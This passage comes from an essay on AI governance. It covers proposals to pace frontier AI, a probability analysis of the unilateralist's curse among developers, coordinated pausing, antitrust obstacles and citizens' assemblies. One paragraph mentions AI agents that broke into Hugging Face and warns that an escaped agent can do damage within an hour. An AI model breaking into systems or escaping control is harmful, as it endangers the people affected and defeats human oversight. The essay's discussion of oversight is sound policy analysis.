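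His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

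The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law to do this. The law would include the outside testing and the power to block releases that Amodei already supported, but would add a power to block training and require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei still considers stopping AI altogether infeasible and undesirable.

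Altman and Greg Brockman published their own plan a few hours later. They want to limit how far a superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison of the plans, the main difference is who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei relies on the law. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one didn't. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

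By early December there were no new laws on the pace of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

The third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, has led to talks but no limit on development. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Soon afterwards, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

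President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Asked what other safeguards he and Xi had in mind, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters reporting). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he rejected any "globalist" regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The military agreement might keep a person in command of an attack, but it would not slow the training of AI models.

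### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who all want to be safe may act too hastily if each can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper of that name. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and is often the one who has made a mistake.

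Suppose five AI developers are considering a training method that is too dangerous to use. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. If each developer can decide for itself, the chance that at least one uses the method is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer decides for all five, the chance is 10%.

If the five vote and the majority binds them all, at least three have to be wrong at once. There are ten ways to pick three developers out of five and five ways to pick four, so the chance is:

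10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%

A voting rule can also block something useful. In the last column of the table, each developer has an assumed 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe method dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous method goes ahead | Safe method stays unused |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may go ahead alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
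| The majority decides | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Splitting one AI developer into five independent ones would move a country from the second row to the first. No owner would have as much power as before, but the chance of someone using the dangerous method would be four times as high. Spreading ownership can therefore reduce owner-control risk while raising autonomous-AI risk, unless the new owners have to decide together.

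Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or defer to the group even when they feel sure. Each could also correct for the curse privately. The winner of an auction should suspect that she overestimated the prize's value, since everyone else bid less. Similarly, if four competent rivals have all rejected a method, a developer should doubt its own safety tests of that method.

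### Where the arithmetic fails

The benefit of voting depends on developers making different mistakes. AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers, train their models in similar ways and may rely on the same outside testers. Suppose each of the five still errs 10% of the time, but half the time they all use one flawed test and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. A majority now approves the dangerous method about 5.4% of the time, over six times as often as if they always judged independently. If the errors were always shared, voting would be no better than letting one developer decide. Adding an evaluator with different methods would then help more than adding a sixth company.

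The developers also have a stake in the result. Suppose three of the five have promised investors a new model, and the pressure raises their chance of wrongly approving the method to 50%, while the other two stay at 10%. The majority would then wrongly approve it 20% of the time. A single decider with nothing to gain and a 10% error rate would do so half as often.

Financial incentives create another problem that better judgement can't solve. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same outcome, but somebody is mistaken about how to achieve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company may use a method it knows is dangerous because it expects its rivals to use it. Showing that company evidence of the danger won't stop it. It will stop only if somebody can detect what it is doing and impose a large enough penalty, so evaluators inside the companies would help even if they had no vote.

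Voting is also slow, and an escaped agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. If Hugging Face's security staff had needed to consult four other companies before locking out the agents that broke in, the agents would have had more time to do damage. One person should be able to stop a dangerous system, while restarting it could require several people to agree. False alarms are less of a risk if the stop expires after a few days unless a larger group renews it.

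False alarms matter more when one company's failed test halts the whole industry. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a model fails a safety test. They could pause voluntarily, by mutual agreement, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. In the version with a shared auditor, every participant stops if any participant's model fails. If the auditor tested one harmless model from each of five companies and wrongly failed 5% of such models, there would be a 23% chance that all five companies had to stop unnecessarily.

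Such delays also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei gives AI's benefits as one reason not to halt its development. A majority vote also doesn't correct a bias that most voters share. If each developer wrongly rejected safe methods 60% of the time, a majority would reject them 68% of the time.

The case for deciding jointly is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, the voters have independent evidence, and there is time to consult them. A decision to let AI systems train their successors without human supervision could meet all three conditions. A routine software update meets none, so a company can reasonably decide on it alone.

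### An agreement among executives

Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could privately agree on a limit to how fast AI is developed. They would be deciding jointly, but nobody elected any of them, and the billions of people affected would have no say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race for customers and investors is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If everyone had slowed down equally, Anthropic could have kept its lead.

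David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture because its fixed costs would be too high for businesses that build many small, specialised models. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

A badly designed slowdown could also increase the executives' power. Musk replied to Amodei's September essay that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, the public would see slower progress while the companies went on building stronger systems for themselves. Forethought's report on coups warns about this kind of exclusive access. A limit on releases alone would miss these internal systems, as would an audit law that covers only models on sale.

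In a post on 14 September, Altman named both dangers: humans losing control to AI, and power concentrating in a single person or company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as a protection against concentrated power. But it also proposes that competitors agree on how capable their products may become, which would limit competition on the most important feature they sell. If the members of such an agreement set the limits, judged compliance and decided who could join, power would be concentrated in a small group of companies instead of one.

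Governments have a better claim to decide, though they may not set the pace that safety researchers want. A democracy can decide to go faster. Among elected leaders, Trump opposes anything that would hold AI back, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The advantage of a democratic decision is that people who dislike the result can campaign against it and replace those responsible.

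### Antitrust law

American law treats companies that agree to slow down together differently from a company that slows down alone. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two oil companies break the law if they agree to pump less so that prices rise, but either one may decide by itself to pump less.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so customers get less for their money (Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). They cite the executives' approving replies to the essay and the July letter. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or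 to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

The evidence for an agreement looks weak. Saying in public that the industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing on who will train which model and when. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators was more definite, but it covered inspections, not how much either company would produce. OpenAI's later proposal carries more legal risk, because companies that privately adopted its thresholds would be agreeing to limit their products.

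AI labs that agree to slow down for safety reasons might still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that American specialists feared a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement. By November, lawyers were publishing practical advice on the subject, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

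Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers more protection. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the administration would have to want AI to slow down to use it this way.

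Congress could also set the limit itself, and companies that obeyed a statute would not be conspiring. Antitrust law therefore shifts the decision from a few executives towards elected politicians, which is a useful protection against owner control. But until Congress acts, antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to escape the prisoner's dilemma, so some of the autonomous-AI risk remains.

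### Asking the public

People outside the companies have mostly had to express their views through petitions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, and AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Such a petition shows that many people care, but signatories are self-selected, so it can't show what the public as a whole wants.

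AI companies have tried asking more representative groups about their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe training one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social characteristics and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

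OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 about how its models should behave. It reported that they mostly agreed with its rules, and it changed some of the rules they disagreed with. Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss how AI chatbots should treat their users.

These exercises show that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI system, but each company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Participants discussed how a model should behave, not whether the company should build a more powerful one. Adding a principle about disability is a much smaller concession for a company than delaying a flagship model by six weeks.

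A citizens' assembly can address larger questions. Its organisers choose members by lot to reflect the population, and the members hear from experts and debate before they vote. Belgium convened 60 citizens in this way in 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, to say what they wanted from European AI policy. They met over three weekends and produced non-binding recommendations.

An Irish assembly on a different subject, abortion, had a clearer way to influence the law because parliament and then the voters could act on its recommendation. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended replacing it. A parliamentary committee then examined their proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

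An assembly would avoid some of the problems of a vote among AI companies. Few of its members would own AI shares, and none would be competing to release a model. But they would depend on experts to tell them how dangerous a training method was, so if the experts were wrong, all the members could be wrong too. An assembly would also be too slow to approve individual models, since more than a year passed between the Irish assembly's vote and the referendum.

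The assembly could instead decide questions that change more slowly, such as how much risk of losing control is acceptable, or who may overrule a company that wants to continue. Independent evaluators could then apply those rules to each model, and any evaluator could order a short halt. Legislators would have to give these decisions legal force, since otherwise a company could dismiss the assembly's advice and still decide alone.
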